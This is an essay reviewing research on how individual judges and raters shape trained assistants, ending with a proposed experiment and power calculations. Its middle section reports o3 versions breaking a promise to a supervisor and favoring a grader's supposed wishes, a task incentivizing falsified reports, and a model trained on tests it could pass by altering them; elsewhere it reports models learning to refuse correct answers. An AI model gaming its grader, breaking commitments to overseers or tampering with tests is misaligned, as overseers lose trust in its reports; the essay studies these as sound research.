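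Part of the remaining difference may come from how much the rubrics left for the judge to decide. Liu and colleagues' judges read the whole list of criteria and gave one overall score, so each judge had to decide how much every criterion counted. In *QUBRIC*, the judge answered yes or no to one criterion at a time, and a fixed formula combined the answers. Its researchers also tried to put the necessary facts into the criteria. For example, a judge can check whether a reply "explains that water expands when freezing due to hydrogen bonding" without knowing any chemistry, but needs some chemistry to decide whether an explanation is scientifically accurate.

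Judges agreed more on criteria that contained the facts (0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than on those that didn't (0.61), although the second figure comes from only 59 criteria. Similarly, Dora and Felix would probably agree on whether a reply asks how many months of rent the savings would cover, but they would be much less likely to agree on whether it "gives proper weight to the financial risk". A very specific rubric therefore shifts influence from the judge to whoever writes the rubric.

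The judges made different mistakes even with shared criteria. Human annotators checked 100 verdicts and found that Qwen3-235B had wrongly passed 16 and wrongly failed 1, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had wrongly passed 1 and wrongly failed 18. The models trained with the two judges still performed similarly, probably because the training method, GRPO, compares each reply with other replies to the same question, so a judge's general strictness largely cancels out. Strictness couldn't cancel out in Yue and Vance's experiment, because "I don't know" earned the same reward however strict the judge was.

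The two studies also differed in model size, tasks and training data, so the explanation about rubrics is still only plausible. A direct test would train one model with several judges, once with overall scores and once with separate yes-or-no criteria.

### Can several judges correct one another?

If judges make different mistakes, combining them should help. Liu and colleagues tried this with pairs of judges. Averaging Gemini's and DeepSeek's scores gave a result of 0.307 on the medical test, between the results for each judge alone (0.296 and 0.338). When the researchers also ignored the roughly 5% of replies on which the two judges strongly disagreed, the result rose to 0.347.

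The best method also gave more weight to the more confident judge. Suppose one judge puts all its probability on a score of 4 out of 5, while another splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5. The plain average of their expected scores is 3.5, but the weighted average is 3.83 because the second judge's uncertainty reduces its weight. Combining this weighting with dropping disagreements raised the medical score to 0.364 for DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini. On the science test, the same approach scored 0.412, but its lead over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

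Chance may explain some of the medical results too. The researchers trained five models per judge for the science test, but report no repeat runs for the medical one. On a shorter version of the medical test, ignoring 5% of replies gave a score of 0.330, ignoring 2% gave 0.273, and ignoring none gave 0.314. There is no obvious reason why ignoring 2% would lower the score so much if ignoring 5% raises it. If the gap of 0.057 between the 5% and 2% scores was mostly run-to-run variation, the gap of 0.043 between the best and worst single judges could be too.

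Combining judges doesn't remove errors they share. Yue and Vance trained models on the majority verdict of five judges, using the same strict standard. The majority rejected ten or eleven of the twelve correct answers about former states, and the trained models refused to name 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the capitals they had known. Among the four judges the researchers compared, when one rejected a correct answer to this kind of factual question, at least two of the others usually rejected it too.

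Dropping disagreements has a different drawback when the judges have different values. If Dora and Felix scored the bakery replies, the method would discard the ones they differed on most, and the assistant would learn mainly from what they agreed on. Liu and colleagues warn of a similar problem with safety, since one judge may be right about a danger the other missed.

### Pleasing the grader

So far, the judge's preferences have changed the model's habits. A model might also learn to work out what its judge prefers and provide it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in four versions of OpenAI's o3. The versions were saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

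To change what a model believed about the people and systems around it, researchers fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the automatic grader preferred one coding style and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents never showed an AI following either preference, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. They stated both preferences because a model that learned only about the grader's might assume that everyone else shared it.

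The researchers used three harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Adding ordinary users and, as a control, EU law gave six pairs of authorities. Testing every style and pair in both directions took 36 fine-tuned copies of each version of o3. Across 14 coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three authorities, while their preferences among those three changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others.

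A second experiment gave the model a more important choice. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but breaking the promise would let it finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader wanted the task done and leadership wanted honesty | Believed the grader wanted honesty and leadership wanted the task done |
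|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Before it learned from any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did in the 87% condition, so the large change came from teaching it that the grader wanted honesty. The late version was also much more sensitive to the grader's supposed wishes in a second task that gave it an incentive to falsify reports.

A model that seeks approval can look the same as one that has adopted its trainer's priorities. Suppose one assistant has learned to care about a user's savings. Another has learned to give whatever reply it expects to score well, and Dora's choices have taught it that cautious replies do. Both will be cautious as long as they expect a grader like Dora. If they come to expect a grader like Felix, the first should stay cautious and the second should become bolder, even though Felix hasn't judged any replies.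 Dora's and Felix's models could therefore differ a lot in one test and hardly at all in another, depending on who they expect to score them.

The quality of the grading may affect how strongly a model adapts its style to its beliefs about the grader. The nonprofit Redwood Research trained gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks that it could pass by altering the tests. Højmark and colleagues then ran the experiment on loops and list-building code. Beliefs about the grader shifted the trained model's style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

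When the researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please one particular authority, it usually identified the right one. But for the model trained to please users, it ranked the grader above users on three of four tasks. The documents could also have changed the o3 models in unintended ways. The results come from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. The grader in the documents was an automatic system, so the results don't show whether models form similar expectations about human raters.

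### Letting two models argue

A confident wrong answer can also persuade a judge. One proposed safeguard is debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges in five experiments with 507 human participants. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over little-known facts about science and technology, and about half the participants began with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

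The human judges picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% of the time after it. Another group heard from a single AI adviser, which the researchers had assigned either the true or the false side. This didn't help, as the group's accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger AI judges already had most of the facts, so they had less to gain from debate. Even after its drop, Claude Sonnet 4 was right much more often than the human judges.

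Groups of people did best when they voted and more confident members' votes counted for more, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Adding more AI judges did not reliably improve accuracy. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so discussion favored correct answers. The researchers changed the models and the personas together, so it isn't clear which made the difference.

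Carro and colleagues measured accuracy on questions that had a correct answer, and they did not train any model on the judges' decisions. If Dora and Felix disagreed only because she overestimated how many bakeries fail in their first year, a debate could correct her, and they might then choose the same reply. But they might accept the same figure and still disagree about whether the risk is worth taking. The study doesn't show whether debate would bring such judges closer together or push them further apart.

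### From AI judges to human trainers

The finding about patterns probably also applies to people, because a model learns from the verdicts, whoever gave them. Yue and Vance produced the same loss of capitals with fixed lists of verdicts and no judge. If Dora had rejected the same twelve answers under the same conditions, the effect should have been the same. With RLHF, her choices would first train a reward model, which might learn a different pattern.

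The size of the effect would depend partly on how consistent she is. In another of Yue and Vance's tests, rejecting 80% of the correct answers to one type of question raised refusals of new questions of that type by 39 percentage points, while rejecting 50% raised them by only 10. Halfway between Dora and Felix, the effect could be much smaller than half of Dora's. This is one reason to expect pooled human feedback to have a weaker effect than a single AI judge, although people who share a habit, such as preferring longer replies, could still have a strong one. Yue and Vance did not compare their judges' errors with those of human raters.

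Differences between AI judges also reflect both taste and ability. One judge may train a better medical assistant because it knows more medicine or applies the rubric more accurately, so the gap between two judges' results doesn't predict the gap between two equally skilled people with different values. Asking one AI model to play both Dora and Felix would make ability more equal, but simulated users have been a poor match for the real individuals they were meant to represent.

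## Why has the effect of individual trainers been studied so little?

Researchers have long studied the people who label data for AI. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Annotates in NLP?* that a 2011 review already covered 96 studies of annotators and how well they agree. Many studies now also cover personalised models, disagreement between raters and differences between groups.

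Related questions have been studied, but hardly anyone has trained one whole assistant on one person's judgments and another on a different person's, then repeated both runs to rule out chance. Studies of raters usually examine only their ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues, for example, measured how removing inconsistent raters changed majority verdicts on harm, not how it would change a trained model. Studies that do train models mostly use pooled or artificial feedback.

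No researcher appears to have published a reason for not running this experiment. Several well-documented conditions would discourage it, but the claim that they caused the neglect is an inference.

### The question in 2019 and 2022

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, came close to asking how individual trainers affect the result in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They wanted to know whether people are good enough judges to train AI through debate, and whether the resulting AI would be aligned if the judge were a random person with no training. They suspected there might be a threshold of ability above which debate corrects a judge's mistakes and below which it amplifies the judge's biases. In that case, two people of only slightly different ability could train very different systems if they fell on opposite sides of the threshold.

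Language models could not yet debate well, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people played the debaters and the experimenters knew the right answers. That design measures differences in skill, not in values. They also wrote mainly about aligning AI with one person, because they thought this was already hard enough.

OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists*, which announced the paper, mentions as a first step a workshop that several OpenAI researchers helped organise. Experiments on human judges followed, including a study of debates by Carro and colleagues, but Carro and colleagues trained no models.

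In *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), the psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that researchers usually seemed to picture either a single user or all of humanity. He pointed to the cases in between, such as a household robot that serves two parents, a teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's. One reply was that designers could start from their own definition of human values, with help from a random sample of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Another was that there was plenty of easier work to do first, such as preventing outcomes nobody wants, like an AI that tortures everyone to death.

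Research on serving people with conflicting values has grown a lot since then, though there is no evidence that Miller's post caused this. Examples include PRISM, *Collective Constitutional AI* and Community Alignment. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) found no sign that the leading developers had adopted such ideas in their main models, apart from a statement on disability rights in Claude's constitution that probably came from the public's principles.

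Miller's question is also about whose interests an AI should serve, which is separate from whose judgments shaped it. The household robot could serve all five people without having learned from any of them.

### Which datasets identify their raters?

To train a model on Dora's choices, a researcher has to be able to find them in the data. Only some major public datasets make this possible.

| Dataset | Who judged | Can researchers pick out one person's choices? |
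|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's summary comparisons (2020) | Paid workers | Yes, each worker has a code |
| HH-RLHF (2022) | Crowd workers | No |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | GPT-4 | There were no human raters |
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 participants | Yes |
| MultiPref (2024) | 227 raters | Yes |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 3,603 raters | Yes |

Some datasets in the table identify raters, including the oldest, OpenAI's *summarize from feedback*, which lists a worker code with each comparison. Researchers could also collect new data. Missing rater identifiers therefore can't fully explain why the effect of individual trainers has been studied so little.

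The gaps are inconvenient because HH-RLHF would otherwise be unusually suitable for studying individual trainers. The dataset, which Anthropic released with *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), contains about 160,000 comparisons. Chalkidis puts the rater teams in the early company projects at 30 to 40 people. If 40 people had shared the work evenly, each would have made about 4,000 comparisons. In MultiPref, which has four judgments on each of about 10,000 pairs, the average is only about 176 per person.

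Some datasets include individual scores but no code that links each person's scores across items. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) report in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that HelpSteer2, from the chip company NVIDIA, originally gave only the average of several people's scores, and that NVIDIA later added the individual ones. Individual scores show how much people disagreed about an item, but without a linking code, researchers can't learn what one person prefers in general.

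Even when a dataset has such codes, a random sample of comparisons can include very few from each person. *ResponseRank* (2025) warns that sampling MultiPref this way could leave some raters with only one comparison. The study needed to compare judgments by the same person, so it sampled by rater instead, keeping each person's sampled comparisons together.

### The habit of looking for one right answer

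Standard preference training assumes, as Cao and colleagues state explicitly, that the data approximates one true set of preferences. Their data based on UltraFeedback didn't name the raters, so they treated all the judgments as the work of one virtual annotator, on the grounds that two raters can be replaced by one with their average reliability. If Dora were right 90% of the time and Felix 70%, and they did equal shares of the work, they would be treated as one person who is right 80% of the time, and any difference in what they want would be lost.

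Xu and colleagues trace the assumption that disagreement means error to early language technology, when experts labelled things like parts of speech and the assumption was usually right. It holds less well for ratings of chatbot replies. According to their summary of *Diverging Preferences* (2024), raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples in the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets, and simple error explained fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

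Some projects remove disagreement on purpose. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five people scored each pair of replies from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and the researchers kept the three scores that agreed most. Suppose five raters gave the bakery replies −3, −2, −2, 2 and 3. The researchers would record that the first reply is better and discard the scores of the two people who clearly preferred the second. If the three closest scores were more than 2 points apart, the researchers dropped the pair, partly because such a task might be "overly subjective".

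The remaining scores agree very closely, at 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues credit the filtering, careful recruitment and quality control, so the figure doesn't measure how much people agree before the filtering removes outliers.

Recruitment can narrow the differences between trainers before they start work, as OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT did. But Anthropic's 2022 project chose its main raters for how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were, not for whether they agreed with the researchers. Average agreement between raters and researchers was only about 63%. Selecting for agreement is therefore common but not universal, and it can't explain why nobody used a less selective pool like Anthropic's to compare individual raters.

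Another reason is the instructions raters receive. Zhang and colleagues told Community Alignment's raters to follow their own opinions, but noted that preference projects often ask people to apply an outside standard. Researchers who ask everyone to apply the same standard have little reason to wonder what each person would have chosen without it.

### Too little data, too many runs

One person can judge only a limited number of pairs. At one pair a minute, Dora could judge 14,400 in a six-week contract of eight-hour days. Chalkidis reports that early company projects used 50,000 to 200,000 pairs, so Dora could supply between 7% and 29% of them. Later projects used millions of pairs, so her share of those would be smaller.

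This rules out copying a company's full training process with a single rater, but smaller experiments are still possible. Chen and colleagues trained recognisably different adapters on at most 300 examples per person, although those examples included written explanations.

The number of training runs is another obstacle. Comparing two trainers with three runs each requires training six models, and a study of trainers in general needs many more than two people. This is a good reason not to attempt such a study on the largest models, but a much weaker one for small models, since Yue and Vance completed 814 runs. However, they used AI judges and artificial graders, so they avoided the slow work of recruiting people and waiting for them to finish.

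The experiment also requires expertise in both machine learning and experiments on people. Irving and Askell argued that most AI safety researchers had a background in machine learning, which they did not consider enough to run careful experiments on people. As a result, one group of researchers may have measured people while another measured models, but this is a guess.

### What companies don't publish

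The developers with the most data disclose little about it. Chalkidis searched public documents on six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) for answers to ten questions, including who chose the goals of training and how the company hired its raters. Most of the useful answers came from 2022 and 2023. After that, developers published little or no information about alignment data. The Gemma and Qwen documents contained no information about how raters were hired, and HH-RLHF was the only preference data that any of the six projects had published. Meta, for example, collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but did not release them.

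Secrecy may not be the only reason. Chalkidis also suggests that developers shifted their attention to reasoning and other new abilities, or had nothing new to report about human feedback. Lambert points out that outsiders can't even compare a finished model's behaviour with the instructions its raters received. They also can't tell whether a company has compared individual trainers privately, so unpublished studies may exist.

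Academic researchers often leave out the same details. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to examine 2,667 labelling tasks in 1,603 language-technology papers from 2018 to 2025. The papers described how labellers were recruited for 90.4% of the tasks, but described the labellers' training for only 18.7% and their language proficiency for 24.0%. Papers that used people to evaluate models reported less than papers that built datasets. Reporting across the field may be worse than these figures, because the search favoured papers that mentioned human labelling prominently. Labellers may have received training that a paper doesn't describe, but the omission makes it hard to connect a result to the people who did the labelling.

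Ratings in the HelpSteer3-Preference dataset may depend on which company managed the raters. Raters managed by Scale AI often called one reply clearly better, while those managed by another company, Translated, more often gave scores close to a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI might train its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments. But the two groups worked on different material, and Translated's may have been easier, with smaller differences between the replies. Having both groups rate the same pairs of replies would help separate these explanations.

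### Has AI replaced the raters?

Part of the neglect could come from a belief that human raters are being phased out. Chalkidis reports that the developers of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 acknowledge that AI models generated most of their training data. Programs that check answers now provide much of the reward in mathematics and coding.

The arrival of AI judges doesn't explain this gap very well, because researchers didn't compare individual trainers in 2022 either, when human comparisons were central to their projects. Human raters are also still in use. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists despite having some of the strongest models, and Anthropic's 2026 system card still describes crowd workers choosing between replies. AI judges probably explain more about where researchers turned their attention afterwards, because they let researchers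 change the judge and repeat the training without recruiting anyone.

### Is the neglect reasonable?

There is a good case for giving the effect of individual trainers low priority. More than 6,400 people contributed to HelpSteer3-Preference, so replacing one of them would hardly change the data. Many preferences are widely shared, and InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of raters outside their training data almost as well as those of raters in it. Written rules remove some of the remaining differences. A researcher worried about catastrophe could add that two trainers who differ in other ways would both reject a model that deceives its users or helps to build weapons, and that getting models to avoid such behaviour reliably is more urgent.

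Researchers have also expected individual quirks to average out. Anthropic gave raters loose instructions in its 2022 project, partly in the hope of benefiting from the "wisdom of the crowd". But Irving and Askell pointed out that a majority vote strengthens whatever tendency its members share. If three people each have a 40% chance of judging correctly and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

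A large pool of raters can also include only a few who judge a particular language or subject. Indonesian makes up 2.1% of the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference, or about 170 pairs, which a handful of people could have judged. If Dora is one of three raters with enough business experience to judge questions about bakeries, she supplies a third of the feedback on bakeries, even if thousands of people rate everything else. Developers who hire specialists for difficult subjects may therefore make individual trainers more important, even as the total number of raters grows.

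Neglecting individual influence is hardest to justify for the people who write the rules, because their influence isn't averaged out across many people. Askell wrote most of Claude's constitution. She was also the lead author of a 2021 paper that proposed training assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless. Chalkidis found that all six model families followed those three goals in one form or another. Askell and her co-authors said they chose the goals because they were "simple and memorable" and seemed to cover most of what people want from an aligned AI.

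## What experiment would settle the question?

The obvious experiment is to train one model on Dora's judgments and another on Felix's, then compare them. The main obstacle is that even two models trained on the same judgments can behave differently, because the training software uses a number called a seed to shuffle the examples and set some starting values at random.

### How much do models trained on the same data differ?

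In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on everyday questions and answers, using five random seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model helped with. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model helped with 73% of the requests after training with one seed and 82% after training with another. If a different person had trained each of these two models, an experimenter might have concluded that the second trainer makes models more dangerous.

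Some of that gap came from randomness in how a model words its replies, since repeated tests of the same model gave different scores. Fine-tuning still made every model clearly more harmful than it was before, so an effect that large can be detected despite this randomness.

Small effects may be hard to distinguish from random variation between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek. The same training with three different seeds produced scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 out of 100. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training method they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written. They calculated that confirming their largest effect (6.3 points) would take about 11 runs of each version, and confirming a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. Three runs also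 give only a rough estimate of the variation between seeds. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

Some other behaviours varied much less across the same three runs. The models always reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. But the share of answers that ignored the requested format ranged from 3% to 41%. Researchers therefore have to measure run-to-run variation separately for each behaviour.

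Training runs with the same reward can produce different results, and testing a model on more questions doesn't remove that variation. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a model to decide when to speak up in a group conversation. One objective rewarded only correct decisions, while the other also rewarded decisions that depended on the model's written reasoning. They ran each objective with three seeds and estimated how much the decisions depended on the content of the reasoning. The estimates were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for the first objective, and +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063 for the second. Runs with the same objective could differ by more than the two objectives' averages did.

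Each of the six results was statistically significant, including the negative one. But each test covered many conversations and only one training run, so it could not separate the effect of the objective from chance variation in that run. Mendi and Bent conclude that the unit of analysis should be the training run. By the same logic, asking one of Dora's models ten thousand questions would measure that model precisely but would be a poor measure of Dora's influence.

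The noise may be more manageable for opinions. Liu and colleagues trained models on mixtures of Democrats' and Republicans' survey answers and repeated the training with three seeds. The agreement score runs from 0 to 1, and its typical standard deviation was between 0.012 and 0.076, depending on the model and method. For SFT followed by DPO, it was only 0.012 to 0.023. However, their simulated trainers never contradicted themselves, and real people's choices might make training less repeatable.

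RLHF would add another source of variation, the reward model. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) found that reward models trained independently on the same preference data can disagree substantially. An experimenter using RLHF would have to retrain the reward model for every run, so DPO is simpler for a first experiment.

### One set of models for each trainer

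The experimenter first recruits twenty people at random from the population the result should apply to. *Random Effects in CRD*, a set of Purdue University lecture notes on experimental design, explains why with the example of reading ability in schools. Estimating how much classes vary in general requires a random sample of classes, unlike comparing ten particular classes. An experimenter who picked Dora and Felix because they disagree would learn how much two trainers' models can differ, but not how much the choice of trainer usually matters.

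All twenty people judge the same 2,000 pairs of replies and are told to follow their own opinions. That is close to the 2,500 examples in each of Liu and colleagues' training sets, although people who sometimes contradict themselves may need to judge more. The experimenter prepares the replies and makes sure they really differ, for example by opening one with the savings and the other with the bakery. Each person sees the pairs in a different order, so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same ones. A few dozen pairs include a factual mistake, which helps to identify trainers who differ more in skill or care than in taste.

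The experiment keeps pairs on which raters disagree. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a standard process that discards pairs on which fewer than 70% of raters agree, but doing so here would remove much of what the experiment is meant to measure.

The experimenter then puts one base model through SFT once and copies the result. They train each copy with DPO on one person's choices, keeping β and the other settings the same. They train three models per person, each with a different seed, for 60 models in all. The people and AI judges who score the models' replies don't know whose choices were used to train which model.

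A follow-up could replace the fixed replies with each model's own and collect new judgments on those.

### Controls

All three of Dora's models learn from the same 2,000 choices, so any slips she made that week would affect all of them and look like a lasting difference between her and Felix. Each trainer therefore judges all the pairs again at least six weeks later, and the experimenter trains three more models on each trainer's new choices. If Dora's later models resemble her earlier ones no more than they resemble Felix's, her influence was probably temporary.

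Another control shuffles the trainers' labels. For each pair of replies, the experimenter randomly reassigns the twenty choices among the twenty trainers. Each resulting set of labels mixes many people's choices and reflects no consistent taste. If models trained on the shuffled sets differ from one another as much as the real trainers' models do, there is little reason to attribute the differences between the real trainers' models to the trainers' consistent preferences.

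Chen and colleagues used the same idea to check whether their four annotators had distinctive writing habits. They shuffled the names on each item's explanations 5,000 times, and the annotators differed considerably more under their real names than under the shuffled ones. The proposed experiment would go further by training models on the shuffled choices.

The experimenter also trains three pooled models. For each pair of replies, a pooled model learns from one randomly chosen trainer's judgment, so it gets as much data as a model trained by one person. Comparing the two kinds of model shows how much individual trainers' models differ from the one a company would ordinarily produce. A variation would replace Dora's judgments in the pool with more of Felix's and measure how much the model changes.

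Finally, the experimenter repeats everything on a second base model, because the base model also affects how an assistant behaves. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two base models on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds per combination. They tested the resulting models for 32 cognitive biases, such as changing an answer when the same facts are worded differently. Models that shared a base model had more similar biases than models that shared fine-tuning data. In the trainer experiment, one base model might produce more cautious assistants whoever trains it, so the experimenter checks whether Dora's models are more cautious than Felix's on both base models.

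### What to measure

The tests should cover superficial habits as well as behaviour that matters for safety.

| Behaviour | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Style | Length, use of headings, and whether a reply about the bakery opens with the savings |
| Opinions | Survey questions with the options in both orders, and open questions on the same subjects |
| Refusals | Dangerous requests, and harmless requests that sound dangerous |
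| Honesty | Whether the model admits that it could not finish a task |
| Sycophancy | Whether the model praises a plan more when the user claims to have written it |
| Deference to instructions | Whether the model stops giving warnings when the user asks it to |

Half of the tests should cover subjects the trainers judged, and the second half subjects nobody judged. If all the training pairs concern careers and money, the second half might concern medicine or school.

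Each test also needs several wordings and several replies per wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that averaging over more questions, wordings and replies reduces the errors caused by question choice, wording and chance. Averaging does not reduce a scoring method's own bias. If an AI judge mistakes politeness for honesty, asking ten times as many questions won't help, so the experimenter should use more than one AI judge and have people check a sample.

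The experiment should also report each behaviour separately. In *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, two runs of preference training on the same data scored 35.0% and 41.5% on questions about four events, but both scored 14.5% on questions about six. A single safety score could similarly hide a difference in refusals.

Testing many behaviours makes a false positive more likely. Measuring six behaviours on two kinds of subject requires twelve tests. If trainers had no effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one test would pass the usual 5% threshold. The experimenter should therefore name one main measure before seeing any results and hold the others to a stricter standard.

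### The trainer's share of the variation

The trainer's share is the part of the variance between models that comes from who trained them:

trainer's share = (trainer spread)² / ((trainer spread)² + (seed spread)²)

The trainer spread is the standard deviation between trainers, after removing random variation between individual runs. The seed spread is the standard deviation between runs that use the same trainer's choices. Purdue University's notes apply the same formula to a supplier's raw material, using three yield measurements from each of five batches. Differences between batches accounted for 86.7% of the variance. In the alignment experiment, trainers correspond to batches and training runs to repeat measurements.

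Suppose the main measure is the fraction of advice replies that open with a warning, the trainer spread is 0.03 (3 percentage points), and the seed spread is 0.04. The trainer's share of the variance is then 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.36.

To check whether there is any trainer effect, the experimenter divides the variation between trainers by the variation between runs for the same trainer. Statisticians call these two quantities mean squares. With three runs per trainer, the expected mean squares have this ratio:

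1 + 3 × (0.03² / 0.04²) ≈ 2.7

Without a trainer effect, the ratio would be 1. Chance could still produce a higher ratio in a given trial, so the result has to pass a threshold that chance alone would exceed only 5% of the time. *Upper Critical Values of the F Distribution*, a table from the US standards agency NIST, gives a threshold of about 1.85 for 20 trainers with three runs each. If there is a trainer effect of the assumed size, the observed ratio would pass this threshold in about 81% of trials.

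Comparing only the two most different trainers would be misleading. Even if trainers made no difference, the highest and lowest of the twenty averages, each taken over three runs, would typically differ by about 0.09.

A large share doesn't necessarily mean a large effect. A trainer spread of 0.003 and a seed spread of 0.004 would also give a share of 0.36, but nobody would notice a difference that small. The share can vary a lot between behaviours. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compared speech models trained with three seeds and three levels of compression. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variance in the gap between ethnic groups, but compression accounted for 87.5% of the variance in the gender gap and 90.8% in the age gap.

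Even a successful trial would leave the share uncertain. If the observed ratio were 2.7, the 95% confidence interval for the share would run from roughly 0.09 to 0.64, which would be good evidence that trainers matter but only a rough estimate of how much.

### What could a smaller trial detect?

The table assumes the same seed spread of 0.04.

| Trainers × runs each | Models | Threshold | Chance of detecting a trainer spread of 0.03 | Trainer spread needed for an 80% chance |
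|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 3 | 60 | 1.85 | 81% | 0.030 |
| 10 × 6 | 60 | 2.07 | 89% | 0.026 |
| 10 × 3 | 30 | 2.39 | 55% | 0.041 |
| 6 × 3 | 18 | 3.11 | 38% | 0.055 |

An experiment with ten trainers and six runs per trainer would detect the effect slightly more often than one with twenty trainers and three runs per trainer, and it would take half the human work. But a sample of ten is more likely to leave out an unusual kind of trainer.

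If the seed spread were 0.02, roughly its value for Liu and colleagues' DPO models, even an experiment with six trainers and three runs each would have an 80% chance of detecting a trainer spread of about 0.028. It would be sensible to train several models on one person's choices and measure the seed spread before recruiting anyone else.

Comparing only Dora and Felix would not settle the question. With three runs each and a spread of 0.04 across seeds, their averages would have to differ by about 0.09 to be statistically significant, but two randomly chosen trainers would typically differ by about 0.034.

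### Hours and runs

At one pair a minute, a person would need about 33 hours to judge 2,000 pairs. Twenty people would need about 670 hours in total, or 1,330 hours for 80,000 judgments if they all judged every pair twice. Wages for the 1,330 hours would come to about $21,000 at $15.50 an hour, the minimum that Huang and colleagues paid. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a much higher price of $2 to $5 per human comparison, or $160,000 to $400,000 for all 80,000 judgments. The true cost would depend on how much the experimenter spent on recruitment and quality control.

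Computing would probably be a small expense by comparison. Each base model needs 183 runs: 60 for the main experiment, 60 for the second round of judgments, 60 for the shuffled labels and 3 for the pooled models. Two base models need 366. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports about 20 minutes per run for preference training on a model with 8 billion parameters. At that speed, all 366 runs would take about 122 hours on one chip, not counting the tests afterwards. Larger models and longer replies would take more time.

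### What would each result mean?

If the real trainers' models differed no more than chance would predict on any measure, the experimenter would first need to rule out a faulty setup by adding an artificial trainer who always picks the reply that opens with the savings. If this trainer's models weren't more cautious, perhaps the replies were too similar or the penalty β was too strong. If they were more cautious, the more likely explanation is that real people agree too much, or contradict themselves too often, to produce different models. The twenty-trainer trial would still miss a spread of 0.03 about one time in five, so the experimenter should report the largest effect that the data can't rule out.

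Dora's and Felix's models might instead differ only in style. Choosing trainers would then be mostly a product design decision, and a company could set the tone it wanted through written instructions. But style can affect what people do. A user who reads only the opening of a reply would see the warning about savings from Dora's model but might miss the same warning at the end of the reply from Felix's. It would be worth testing whether readers of the two versions make different decisions.

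An effect might also appear only on subjects the trainers had judged. Dora's models would be more cautious than Felix's about quitting a job, but not about medicine or school. In that case, a developer could limit one person's influence by having many raters judge each subject, where enough qualified raters are available. Before concluding that preferences don't spread to other subjects, the experimenter should test the models on some subjects close to the training data and others further from it, since Dora's caution might extend to buying a house but not to choosing a medicine.

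The most serious result would be a difference in honesty or obedience. To judge how surprising it was, the experimenter would have to look at what the trainers chose. If Felix often preferred replies that hid a business's losses, his models learned dishonesty directly from his choices. It would be much more surprising if he had only preferred a warmer tone and his models then stopped admitting when they had failed at a task. If that happened in both rounds of judgments and on both base models, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Developers could no longer assume that raters' seemingly harmless preferences are safe to train on, and they would need to test for honesty and obedience after changing raters, even if the new raters judged only style.

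The pooled models would help us judge how urgent the problem is. If individual trainers' models differed greatly but the pooled model barely changed when Felix replaced Dora, current practice would already limit a single rater's influence.

### Cheaper substitutes

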